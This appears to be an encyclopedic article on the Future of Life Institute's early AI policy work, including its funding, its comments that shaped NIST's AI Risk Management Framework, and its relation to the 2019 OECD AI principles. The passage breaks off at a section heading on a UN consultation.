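# The Future of Life Institute's early AI policy program, 2019 to 2021

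## The Future of Life Institute and how it came to work on policy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later became a research scientist at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists 2015 as the founding year, which seems inconsistent with the tax return FLI filed for 2014.

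Between 2019 and 2021, FLI did its first sustained work with governments. It sent comments to US federal agencies and backed a bill in Congress. It also supported the AI principles that the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, and helped France and Finland lead a United Nations consultation on AI. A handful of people did this work, and most of what is known about it comes from FLI.

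### Conferences, grants and the Asilomar principles

In its first years, FLI worked with researchers rather than officials. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. In an accompanying open letter, leaders from universities and industry called for "robust and beneficial" AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in a first round of grants. In 2018 it awarded $2 million to ten researchers in a smaller round. Besides engineering, FLI's grants funded The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a project on the ethical and legal oversight of AI and robotics.

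The second big conference, in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI still cites whenever it introduces itself to a government. The principles are 23 short statements about AI research, ethics and longer-term risks. One is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. More than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers and more than 3,500 other people had signed the principles by 2020, according to FLI's *Additional Comments on the White Paper* (2020).

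In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed FLI's principles in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215. A concurrent resolution records the opinion of both chambers. The governor does not sign it, and it creates no duty for any company or agency.

### Why FLI turned to governments

The Future of Life Institute best explained its reasons at the time in *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), a year-end podcast in which the staff described their work. The podcast is promotional, and the speakers were explaining choices they had already made, but their reasons fit together fairly well.

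One reason was that many sets of AI principles already existed. Aguirre noted that many other lists had followed the one from Asilomar, with a lot of overlap. Outside FLI, Kemp, Cihon and other academics from Cambridge and Oxford counted over a dozen sets in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, their submission to a panel of the UN Secretary-General. Most of the sets converged on the common good, avoidance of harm, human rights, fairness, privacy and autonomy. The academics wanted the UN to work out how such principles trade off against each other in practice. Jessica Cussins Newman, then FLI's AI policy specialist, said that 2018 had been a year of writing principles and that in 2019 governments and international bodies wanted to implement them.

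Aguirre also argued that too few people understood both AI and policy to meet governments' growing need for advice, and that FLI had already been in the field for five years. FLI's reputation helped it reach policymakers. Jared Brown, its senior advisor for government affairs, said the Asilomar principles and the safety grants had helped get him "in the room" with them.

Timing also mattered. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) compared AI to the internet, whose workings and economy depended heavily on early policy choices, and warned that laws can outlast their intended lifespan. On that view, even a modest change to an early rule is worth considerable effort. Brown similarly described his daily work as a search for "as many small wins as possible" that might add up over time. He also wanted to make it less odd to talk about global catastrophe with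 security officials.

The topics FLI brought to these officials were mostly not catastrophes, though. It kept a public list of AI policy challenges, which Kemp and colleagues cited in 2019 as having fourteen entries. Davey (2018), in *AI Policy Challenges*, is the same page in a later revision, with ten:

- global governance and international cooperation
- beneficial research and development
- effects on the workforce
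- accountability, transparency and explainability
- surveillance, privacy and civil liberties
- fairness, ethics and human rights
- manipulation
- health
- national security
- artificial general intelligence (AI that equals humans in most or all domains) and superintelligence

Only the last entry is mainly about the risk FLI is best known for. Nearly all the others were already on the agenda of some ministry or agency. This made it easier for FLI to take part in their work, but it also makes FLI's influence harder to isolate, because many other groups were raising the same subjects.

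### People and money

Aguirre led the AI policy effort while also holding a professorship. Brown worked mainly on the United States and the UN. Newman covered AI governance and ethics, and Emilia Javorsky, a physician who joined FLI in 2019, worked on autonomous weapons. Brown and Newman both worked at FLI during 2019, but neither said in the podcast when they had started. Newman signed the open letter of June 2020 as a program lead at the University of California, Berkeley, but she had previously held a Berkeley post alongside her FLI job, so the signature does not show when she left FLI. By August 2021 FLI also had Mark Brakel, later its director of policy, who wrote its feedback to the European Commission that summer, according to the literature note *Brakel2021FLIPosition*.

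FLI seems to have published no annual reports for 2019 to 2021, so its tax returns are the best guide to its size. The figures below come from those returns, as listed on ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | none | $2.35 million |
| 2020 | $0.48 million | $0.47 million | none | $2.36 million |
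| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.07 million | $0.19 million | $537.1 million |

These totals cover everything FLI did, including conferences, grants and podcasts, and don't list policy spending separately. FLI spent about $1.75 million in 2019 and 2020 together, so the policy program cost less than that over those two years. In 2020, the year of its UN role, FLI spent less than in any year since 2014. It also relied on fairly small gifts. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists a general support grant of $176,000 for 2020, which would be more than a third of that year's contributions if all of it arrived within the year.

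FLI reported no wages before 2021, but it probably paid people as contractors. In 2021, it reported wages and also $1.47 million in fees for miscellaneous outside services, according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, another digest of the returns. It had four employees that year. Brown earned $124,136, nearly all of the wages FLI paid to non-officers.

FLI became rich in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI lost $123.6 million on the sale of assets that year but still ended it with more than 200 times the net assets it had at the start. Most of the money went to other charities. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* puts its grants to them in 2022 at $372.7 million, compared with $5.1 million for its own programs.

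The donation came too late for most of the work in this period. The OECD had adopted its principles in 2019, FLI's UN role was in 2019 and 2020, and the bill FLI supported in Congress was law by January 2021. Only the European and US submissions of the second half of 2021 could have benefited. In 2021, FLI also paid $120,000 to The Future Society, another AI policy nonprofit, for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. The larger change came in 2022, when wages for staff other than officers rose to $1.1 million, from about $129,000 in 2021.

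### What the program did

The main acts, in order, were these:

- 2019: FLI comments on drafts by the European Commission's expert group on AI, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, the US housing department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. It also co-hosts a briefing on AI for the California legislature.
- May 2019: FLI endorses the new OECD principles in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2019 Newsletter* (2019).
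- June 2020: the UN Secretary-General publishes a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. FLI serves as a "champion" of its AI recommendation, with France, Finland and two UN organisations.
- June 2020: FLI publishes its open letter to the European Commission on AI regulation.
- January 2021: FLI reports the passage of the National AI Initiative Act, which it had supported throughout 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021).
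- August 2021: FLI publishes its position on the EU's draft AI Act.
- October 2021: FLI comments on NIST's planned AI Risk Management Framework and asks it to account for unlikely but very harmful outcomes, as it reported in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (2021).

FLI's European submissions dealt with binding law more directly than most of its others. After the European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, FLI prepared its response together with research groups at Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford and with The Future Society, and each organisation filed its own, as Brown recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021). FLI made ten recommendations. Its main worry was products that go on learning after sale, because a product checked only once, before it reaches the market,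 may be quite different a year later. FLI therefore asked for repeated safety assessments and for a duty on producers to monitor their systems. It also wanted to restrict the "development risk" defence, which frees a producer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. FLI argued that producers could not claim to be surprised, since everyone already knows these systems can change in unforeseen ways. In the open letter of June 2020, signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell urged the Commission to legislate for future AI as well as for existing systems. FLI published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August 2021. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, summarised its demands, including a ban on AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions, and risk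 assessment of a whole system instead of a single use. FLI also answered a separate consultation on AI liability that summer. Brown thought that European policymakers had received the 2020 responses well, but this is an impression from inside FLI and does not link any provision of EU law to FLI's work.

### Soft law, and how to judge influence

Much of what FLI tried to shape was soft law, meaning principles, guidance and recommendations that governments endorse but courts do not enforce. The OECD principles, the UN Roadmap and California's resolution are soft law, and NIST's framework is voluntary guidance. The AI Act and the National AI Initiative Act are ordinary legislation, or hard law.

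Governments can agree on soft law quickly because they risk little by agreeing. The usual complaint is that a government that ignores a principle faces embarrassment at most. Soft law still matters because officials who later draft a statute, a technical standard or a purchasing rule often start from wording their government has already accepted. It was also practical for an organisation of FLI's size in 2019, because the bodies that write soft law tend to invite outside views, and a written comment requires little beyond the time to write it.

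The low cost of entry has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what a comment achieved. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Six Month Report* (2019) puts the number of submissions to the UN panel on digital cooperation at over 150. When that many groups write in, and most of them want AI to be safe, fair and accountable, nearly all of them can find their wishes in the final text. FLI has made strong claims of this kind. In the Future of Life Institute's *Our work*, it counts among its proudest achievements that the UN Roadmap "adopted" its recommendations on the global governance of AI. Three questions help to test such claims:

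1. Did FLI take part? The best evidence is a document from the body concerned, such as a published comment or a list of participants.
2. Does the final text contain what FLI asked for? A match on specific or unusual wording counts for much more than a match on "trustworthy AI". It counts for nothing if the same words were already in the draft that FLI commented on.
3. Does evidence from outside FLI link the two? An official might credit the comment, a drafting record might trace a change to it, or an independent observer might describe what happened.

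FLI's staff knew that the third question is hard to answer. Brown said in the 2019 podcast that in policy work it is "really hard to see some of the end benefit", because officials seldom explain why they changed a text. He said NIST's plan on AI standards was an exception, because he had spoken to the lead authors and could see the effect of FLI's comments in the final version. That is better evidence than a bare claim of success, but it is still FLI's account of what the authors told him. The test can also miss influence that FLI did have. Brown's favourite part of the job was off-the-record conversation with policymakers, and any influence those conversations had may now be impossible to document.

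## Taking part in United States federal AI policy

Outside groups can also reach the US federal government in ways that leave more of a written record than off-the-record conversation. The easiest to check is the request for comment. An agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, with a draft or a set of questions and a closing date. Anyone may comment, and the agency usually posts the comments. An agency writing a binding rule must respond to the significant points that commenters raise. It has no such duty when it writes guidance, and most federal AI policy of this period was guidance, so a commenter may never learn why the agency accepted or rejected a suggestion.

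Work with Congress is harder to trace. Staff draft much of each bill and often want help with technical subjects, but nobody publishes minutes of their briefings. Once a bill exists, a group can endorse it, suggest wording to its sponsors or press other members to sign on. Sponsors sometimes list endorsements in their press releases, but they rarely mention wording that a group suggested.

Some of this work counts as lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organisation to register if its lobbying costs pass a threshold ($13,000 a quarter in 2020) and an employee both makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Registered organisations must report which bills they lobbied on and which agencies they lobbied. A written answer to a public request for comment does not count as a lobbying contact, so FLI could answer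 any number of these requests without registering. Its support for a bill might have required registration. It is unclear whether FLI registered between 2019 and 2021, but the House and Senate disclosure databases could show this.

### The federal openings of 2019 to 2021

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, in February 2019. Executive orders are instructions to agencies and do not go out for public comment, but this one led to two documents that outside groups such as FLI could comment on: a NIST plan on technical standards, and guidance on regulating AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

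NIST finished the standards plan in August 2019. FLI commented on the plan, and Brown said he could see the effect of FLI's work in it. FLI's later correspondence does little to confirm that. Its 2021 letter to NIST, *Response to the request for Information*, mentions FLI's input on "numerous past documents" but does not name them or repeat what FLI had asked for.

OMB published its draft guidance in January 2020. The draft contained ten principles for agencies deciding whether and how to regulate AI, and the public had 60 days to comment, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues 10 Principles for Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2020). No FLI comment on this draft has been found. *FLI Response to OMB* (2024) is about a different memo, which covers agencies' own use of AI.

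Other groups did respond. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the main lobby for American business, praised the administration's leadership on AI. The privacy group EPIC (2020) asked OMB to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI, require transparency about automated decisions, and ban secret profiling and "unitary scoring", in which a government gives each person a single general-purpose score. The final guidance of November 2020 still covered only AI outside the federal government, so EPIC's first request failed. This can be verified because EPIC's request is on record, whereas FLI has no known request to compare with the result.

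FLI did, however, use the final guidance in its 2021 letter to NIST, quoting OMB's warning that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". FLI had long worried about this, and could now present the concern as the position of the White House budget office.

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. FLI had supported it throughout 2020, but no clause is known to have come from FLI. FLI probably supported the Act partly because it required NIST to write a risk management framework for AI, which FLI later called "a critical capstone" to NIST's work. By comparison, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says it played "a central role" in a national AI strategy for Congress, and names the two representatives it worked with, Robin Kelly and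 Will Hurd, and the resolution that the House passed, H.Res. 1250. This is also a group's account of its own work, but outsiders could check these details.

### What FLI asked NIST for

NIST began work on the framework on 29 July 2021 with a request for information, which is a request for comment made before any draft exists. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), NIST's notice in the Federal Register, extended the deadline to 15 September. FLI's undated response makes ten comments and is the fullest statement of what it wanted from federal AI policy in this period.

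The first comment was about catastrophic risk. FLI wanted NIST to consider small risks that add up when a product reaches millions of people. For example, a recommendation algorithm that radicalises only 0.1% of its users can still harm society as a whole. FLI also wanted NIST to address alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people intended. It argued that powerful, general systems with the wrong goals could behave unpredictably and might threaten human survival.

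FLI then asked NIST not to make risk assessment of general-purpose AI systems depend on knowing their use in advance. Risk assessment usually starts from how people will use a product, but a general-purpose system has no single use, and the public will find uses that its developers never imagined. FLI also asked NIST to add "generality" to its characteristics of trustworthy AI, so that more general systems would get more thorough testing.

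FLI's most unusual request was for a principle of "loyalty". It considered an AI system loyal if it successfully serves its user's goals and interests, and disloyal if it appears to do so while favouring the company that made it. FLI thought loyalty mattered most where AI takes over work from doctors, lawyers, therapists and financial advisers, who have a duty to put their clients first.

FLI's remaining requests were more conventional. It suggested a confidential database of AI incidents, and an ombudsman or whistleblower protection for developers whose managers ignore a risk. It asked NIST to help companies put the OECD principles into practice, since the US government had already endorsed them. It also objected to NIST's remark that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first edition. FLI feared that NIST would leave out risks simply because the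 science was uncertain, and thought this would be negligent if the harm could be irreversible.

### From FLI's letter to the final framework

On 13 December 2021 NIST published a short outline, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). Its overview contains two sentences from FLI's first comment, lightly edited. Both texts describe effects "characterized as being long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". Both also ask for attention to "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects". NIST's edits made the passage milder:

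| FLI's response | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" |
| "proactively ensure the alignment" | "ensure the alignment" |
| "evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |

The match is too long to plausibly be a coincidence. None of the wording is in the question FLI was answering, and NIST wrote that the paper incorporated input from the responses. NIST did not name FLI, but the match is still the best evidence that FLI affected a federal text in this period.

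It is weaker evidence that FLI persuaded anyone, because NIST took passages from other respondents too. One sentence in the concept paper, on how a voluntary framework can "create and safeguard trust at the heart of AI-driven systems", comes almost word for word from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021). NIST's advice that the team identifying risks should be diverse and represent "multiple departments of the organization" closely follows UC Berkeley (2021), a response from six researchers. NIST seems to have assembled parts of the paper from useful passages and then waited to see how readers responded.

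FLI replied on the last day for comments, 25 January 2022. It thanked NIST for its "sensible inclusion" of the passage without mentioning that FLI had written it (Future of Life Institute, 2022). It also raised a new objection to NIST's definition of risk, which included good outcomes as well as bad ones. FLI feared that companies under commercial pressure would document the good outcomes and neglect the bad. It also wanted NIST to recognise that some applications or methods are unacceptable however carefully a company manages them. FLI's own concerns included cyber weapons and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

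NIST published the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 17 March 2022, without FLI's two sentences. It kept only a related remark that some risks "may have a low probability in the short term" but a high likelihood of adverse impacts. NIST had moved towards FLI's view on how to define risk, now describing it as the extent to which an event could affect someone negatively. In its reply, FLI asked NIST to put catastrophic risk back and listed six ways in which risks can build up or stay hidden. One was correlation, where many copies of a system make the same bad decision at once, so that tests of a single copy would miss the problem.

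The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (August 2022) stated that the effects of AI can be lasting or brief, likely or unlikely, systemic or local, and large or small in impact. NIST kept the four descriptions from FLI's original sentence in the same order but paired each with its opposite, so the passage no longer drew attention to rare disasters.

The list is also in the final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST also restored a reference to catastrophic risk, in a different place. It wrote that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. This is arguably stronger than the passage FLI had lost, because it specifies what developers should do. FLI had less success on other points. NIST again framed risk as covering opportunities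 as well as threats, and it declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include neither generality nor loyalty.

### Who else asked for the same things

NIST's concept paper of December 2021 already mentioned stopping development when FLI asked, in January 2022, for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system. NIST published some a year later, but the advice cannot simply be credited to FLI. Even before the concept paper, the Berkeley researchers had asked for the framework to encourage organisations to avoid systems with unacceptable risks. They had also asked NIST to cover global catastrophes, and they sent comments at every later stage, as UC Berkeley recalled in its response to the second draft. Some of them went on to write *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and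 colleagues, 2022), a guide to managing catastrophic risks for users of the framework.

Two think tanks made similar requests. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked NIST to count harm to society, not only to the organisation using the system, when it weighed unlikely events. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* used COVID-19 as an example of what happens when nobody prepares for such risks. The table compares FLI's main requests with those of the other groups.

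| FLI's request | Who else raised it | Final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to unlikely but catastrophic risks | UC Berkeley, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Foundation for American Innovation | Partly: a neutral list of risk types, and advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present |
| Attention to unforeseen uses | UC Berkeley, and NIST in its own request | Yes, as part of robustness |
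| Diverse teams | UC Berkeley | Yes |
| Generality as a characteristic of trustworthy AI | UC Berkeley | No |
| Loyalty as a principle | None of these groups | No |

FLI's most distinctive request was that NIST include loyalty, but NIST left it out. Where NIST did what FLI asked, other groups had asked for the same thing or NIST had raised the subject itself.

FLI and the Berkeley researchers were not entirely independent. Newman, who had been FLI's AI policy specialist, signed the Berkeley response, which cited the Asilomar principles. FLI had also worked with Berkeley groups on the European white paper the year before. Their agreement may therefore reflect the views of one circle of people more than wide demand, and it is hard to say who first had which idea.

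Groups with different aims could make equally good claims to have influenced the framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told NIST that avoiding risk was infeasible for any technology, and that the framework should aim to reduce risk instead. NIST wrote in the final text that "attempting to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive", one page before its advice to stop development where catastrophic risks are present. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, was also pleased that the second draft included some of its earlier feedback.

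In a letter, ACM USTPC, the US policy committee of the computing society ACM, quoted FLI's wording from the concept paper and agreed with it as if it were NIST's own. Read on its own, the letter gives the misleading impression that NIST came up with the idea and the ACM backed it independently. FLI's thank-you letter gives much the same impression.

FLI has since made modest claims about its role in the framework. Its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) called FLI "an active participant" in the process, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote of "extensive feedback". The public record supports both descriptions, and would also support the more specific claim that NIST published FLI's words in December 2021 and dropped them three months later.

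### The framework in 2026

The framework remains voluntary in 2026, and NIST has promised a formal review by 2028. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It did not recommend removing the advice on catastrophic risks.

Some states have given NIST's guidance legal weight. The Foundation for American Innovation had expected that courts and insurers might treat use of the framework as part of due care. Texas has written a version of that idea into its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. If the state accuses a company of breaking the Act, the company can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with the generative AI guide that accompanies NIST's framework.

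## Contributing to the OECD AI Principles of 2019

In its 2021 letter, FLI asked NIST to help companies apply the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's member governments had adopted two years earlier. The OECD wrote the principles less openly than NIST wrote its framework. A group of chosen experts proposed the content, and a committee of government delegates turned it into a text. The clearest way for an outside organisation to take part was a seat in the expert group, which FLI did not have.

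### How the OECD wrote the principles

The OECD had 36 member countries in 2019, most of them rich democracies. It held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. By then, governments were already discussing common guidelines elsewhere. According to the OECD's 2020 book of expert biographies, that discussion began at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, Japan, in April 2016.

The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the main steps:

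1. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which consists of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover.
2. The group, known as AIGO, met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at MIT in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019.
3. The committee drafted a recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019.
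4. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the expert group, also reported in *What are the OECD Principles on AI* (2019) that the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles, so the experts did not make the final decisions. Only about a month passed between the Dubai meeting and the committee's approval, which left anyone outside the expert group and the committee little time to react to a draft.

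National delegations nominated some of the group's experts and the OECD's secretariat invited others, according to slides the OECD prepared while the group was at work. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33 of the 55 members on the OECD's list of participants. Nine came from the four bodies through which business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers advise the OECD. The remaining 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society.

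### What the text says and what force it has

The five principles apply to everyone who develops or operates AI. They say that:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- People should be able to understand its results and challenge those that harm them.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for how it works.

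Five further recommendations apply only to governments, which should invest in AI research, support the data and infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their rules so that developers can test and deploy trustworthy systems, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

OECD recommendations, unlike its decisions, are not legally binding. But the OECD says practice gives them "great moral force", and it expects governments to do their utmost to carry them out. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains. The main check is reporting. Under the 2019 text, the committee had to monitor what governments did and report within five years. James Modrall, a competition lawyer in Brussels, warned companies against ignoring the principles, because legislators could easily write ideas such as transparency and accountability into new laws.

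Six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed up to the OECD principles alongside the 36 members, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At the Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the OECD's. They supported the five principles but only "took note" of the five recommendations to governments. Their support still gave the principles some standing with China and India, which had not signed the OECD text.

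### What FLI contributed

The OECD's list shows no role for FLI. It names 55 members and thanks nine other contributors and eight experts who helped the subgroups, none of them under FLI's name. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an MIT professor, is not on the list. MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative hosted the group's meeting at MIT, and the group's two MIT members were Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle. No written comment from FLI to the OECD has been found.

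FLI's own publications are consistent with this. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) covers the year in which the expert group began. It describes FLI's work with Kevin Kiley, a California State Assembly member, on the resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles, but lists no work with the OECD. In the December 2019 podcast, Newman named the bodies that had received FLI's comments that year and several initiatives in which FLI took part, but did not name the OECD. FLI's *Our history* lists the UN role under 2019 but nothing on the OECD. If FLI had contributed to the first intergovernmental standard on AI, it would probably have said so, since it named a state legislator it had worked with.

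In its May 2019 newsletter, published on 4 June, FLI said that it "strongly endorses" the principles and was pleased by "their many similarities to the Asilomar Principles", but it did not say that the OECD had borrowed anything. Newman also wrote an opinion piece for The Hill, *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, in which she credited the text to more than 50 experts and did not mention any FLI contribution. She praised the principles for uniting countries across regions, emphasizing human rights and democratic values, and covering many of the most critical challenges of AI, including future ones. She also thought they offered NIST a helpful roadmap for its plan on AI standards.

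FLI came closest to claiming influence in the same December podcast. Aguirre named the OECD, the UN and the European Union as bodies that now took AI principles seriously. He then said FLI's policy team was "working hard to positively influence all these efforts", but gave no example involving the OECD.

FLI could have influenced the drafting informally through people it knew. Newman was a research adviser to The Future Society while she worked for FLI. Miailhe sat in the expert group, as did Cyrus Hodes, who helped run The Future Society's AI Initiative and held the seat of the United Arab Emirates. Francesca Rossi, an FLI board member, led work on AI ethics at IBM, and an IBM colleague held one of the business seats. There is no evidence that any of them passed on FLI's views. The only FLI input that certainly existed was the Asilomar text, which had been public since early 2017. An archived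 version of Wikipedia's article on FLI cites a PDF of the text on the OECD's website, so the OECD had a copy at some point.

### How the two texts compare

The two texts are closest in wording on safety. The Asilomar Principles say AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and the OECD says they should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". But the OECD's wording more likely came from its own expert group than from Asilomar. One of the group's subgroups worked on the "AI system lifecycle", and the recommendation defines that term in detail, from design to operation and monitoring.

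The two safety principles also set different standards. The Asilomar principle calls for safety to be verifiable where feasible. The OECD principle says that systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions, which is closer to the language of product safety law. It also calls for continuous risk management. The OECD already had a recommendation on risk management for digital security.

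The texts differ on who is accountable for AI. Asilomar addresses the "designers and builders" of advanced AI and gives them a stake in the moral consequences of its use. The OECD makes everyone with an active role accountable, including the organisations that deploy or operate a system. The OECD text plainly covers a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool, for example, while Asilomar mainly addresses the tool's developer. Asilomar says it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, and the OECD also asks for records of data, processes and decisions so that people can trace what went wrong. Only the OECD says that anyone harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge the decision.

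The Asilomar and OECD principles differ on advanced AI. The last five of the 23 Asilomar principles, as reprinted in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), concern longer-term issues, and the OECD text includes none of them. The table covers the main Asilomar ideas beyond safety and accountability.

| Asilomar idea | Counterpart in the OECD text of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Funding for research on beneficial AI | Yes: public investment in trustworthy AI, including its social and legal questions |
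| Human dignity, rights and privacy | Yes |
| Widely shared benefits | Yes, with more detail on workers and inequality |
| Humans choose which decisions to delegate | Partly: safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" |
| Developers cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Partly: international cooperation, but nothing on competitive races |
| Highly autonomous systems have goals aligned with human values | None |
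| No strong assumptions about the limits of future AI | None |
| Planning for catastrophic or existential risks | None |
| Strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself | None |
| Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | None |
| No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None |

Newman saw the OECD text more favourably, calling it "judiciously forward-looking" because it provides for continual assessment of AI and recognises that risks can emerge unexpectedly. She had a point, as the safety principle applies to very capable systems as much as to simple ones. But nothing in the text suggests that more capable systems might need different treatment. It also defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which leaves little room for the worry that a system might pursue goals nobody intended.

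### Why likeness does not show descent

The ideas the two texts share were widespread by 2018. While the expert group was still meeting, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) found that research institutes, governments and companies were all issuing principles for AI. The OECD's experts would probably have covered safety, privacy and human rights even if they had never read the Asilomar principles.

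Other texts have at least as strong a claim to have influenced the OECD principles. The Universal Guidelines for AI, a set of human rights principles from late 2018, had the support of more than 250 experts and 60 organisations, according to the Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They include a "right to human determination", an unusual phrase that the OECD also used. Marc Rotenberg, whose organisation EPIC promoted the guidelines, was a member of the OECD's expert group. The shared wording and Rotenberg's membership make a stronger case for influence than FLI has, though they are weaker evidence than a drafting record would be. The European Commission's expert group published draft guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in December 2018, and two Commission officials sat in the OECD group. FLI also commented on that draft, but it already contained the phrase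 "trustworthy AI".

The OECD principles leave out Asilomar's distinctive ideas, such as caution about the limits of AI and controls on self-improvement, which would have been better evidence that the OECD drew on Asilomar. The Asilomar principles, which FLI calls "one of the earliest and most influential" sets, may well have helped make AI safety a normal subject for governments. But that kind of influence might not appear in any particular clause, so it can't be measured from the OECD text.

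### Later expert groups and the 2024 revision

After adopting the principles, the OECD replaced the temporary expert group with a standing network of experts. The participant biographies for the network's first meeting, in February 2020, cover Miailhe, Hodes, Clark and Rotenberg, but nobody from FLI.

People with ties to FLI later became prominent in this work. In 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) names Rossi and Stuart Russell, who had signed the Asilomar principles, as two of its three co-chairs. The OECD listed them under IBM and the University of California, Berkeley. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group was to produce a final report, with policy recommendations, on future risks, a subject the 2019 principles had left out. This work and any later place for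 FLI staff in an OECD group came too late to count as input to the principles, which governments had adopted four years earlier. The OECD now uses the acronym AIGO for a permanent working party on AI governance, which can cause confusion.

Governments revised the principles in May 2024. In its proposal for the revision, the OECD cited the rise of models that serve many purposes, generate new content and talk with people. The names of the five principles stayed much the same, but the safety principle changed in substance. Under the current text, there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is closer to FLI's concerns than anything in the 2019 version, although the text still does not mention existential risk or self-improving AI. No evidence has been found that FLI took part in the revision.

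The definition of an AI system also changed in November 2023. It now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer implies that humans define them all.

The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the principles. It has also written guidance for companies on how to look for and deal with harm from AI, and describes this guidance as a tool for applying the principles alongside its older guidelines for multinational enterprises. The guidance covers companies that develop AI, supply inputs for it, or use it.

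## Co-leading the UN consultation on recommendation 3C

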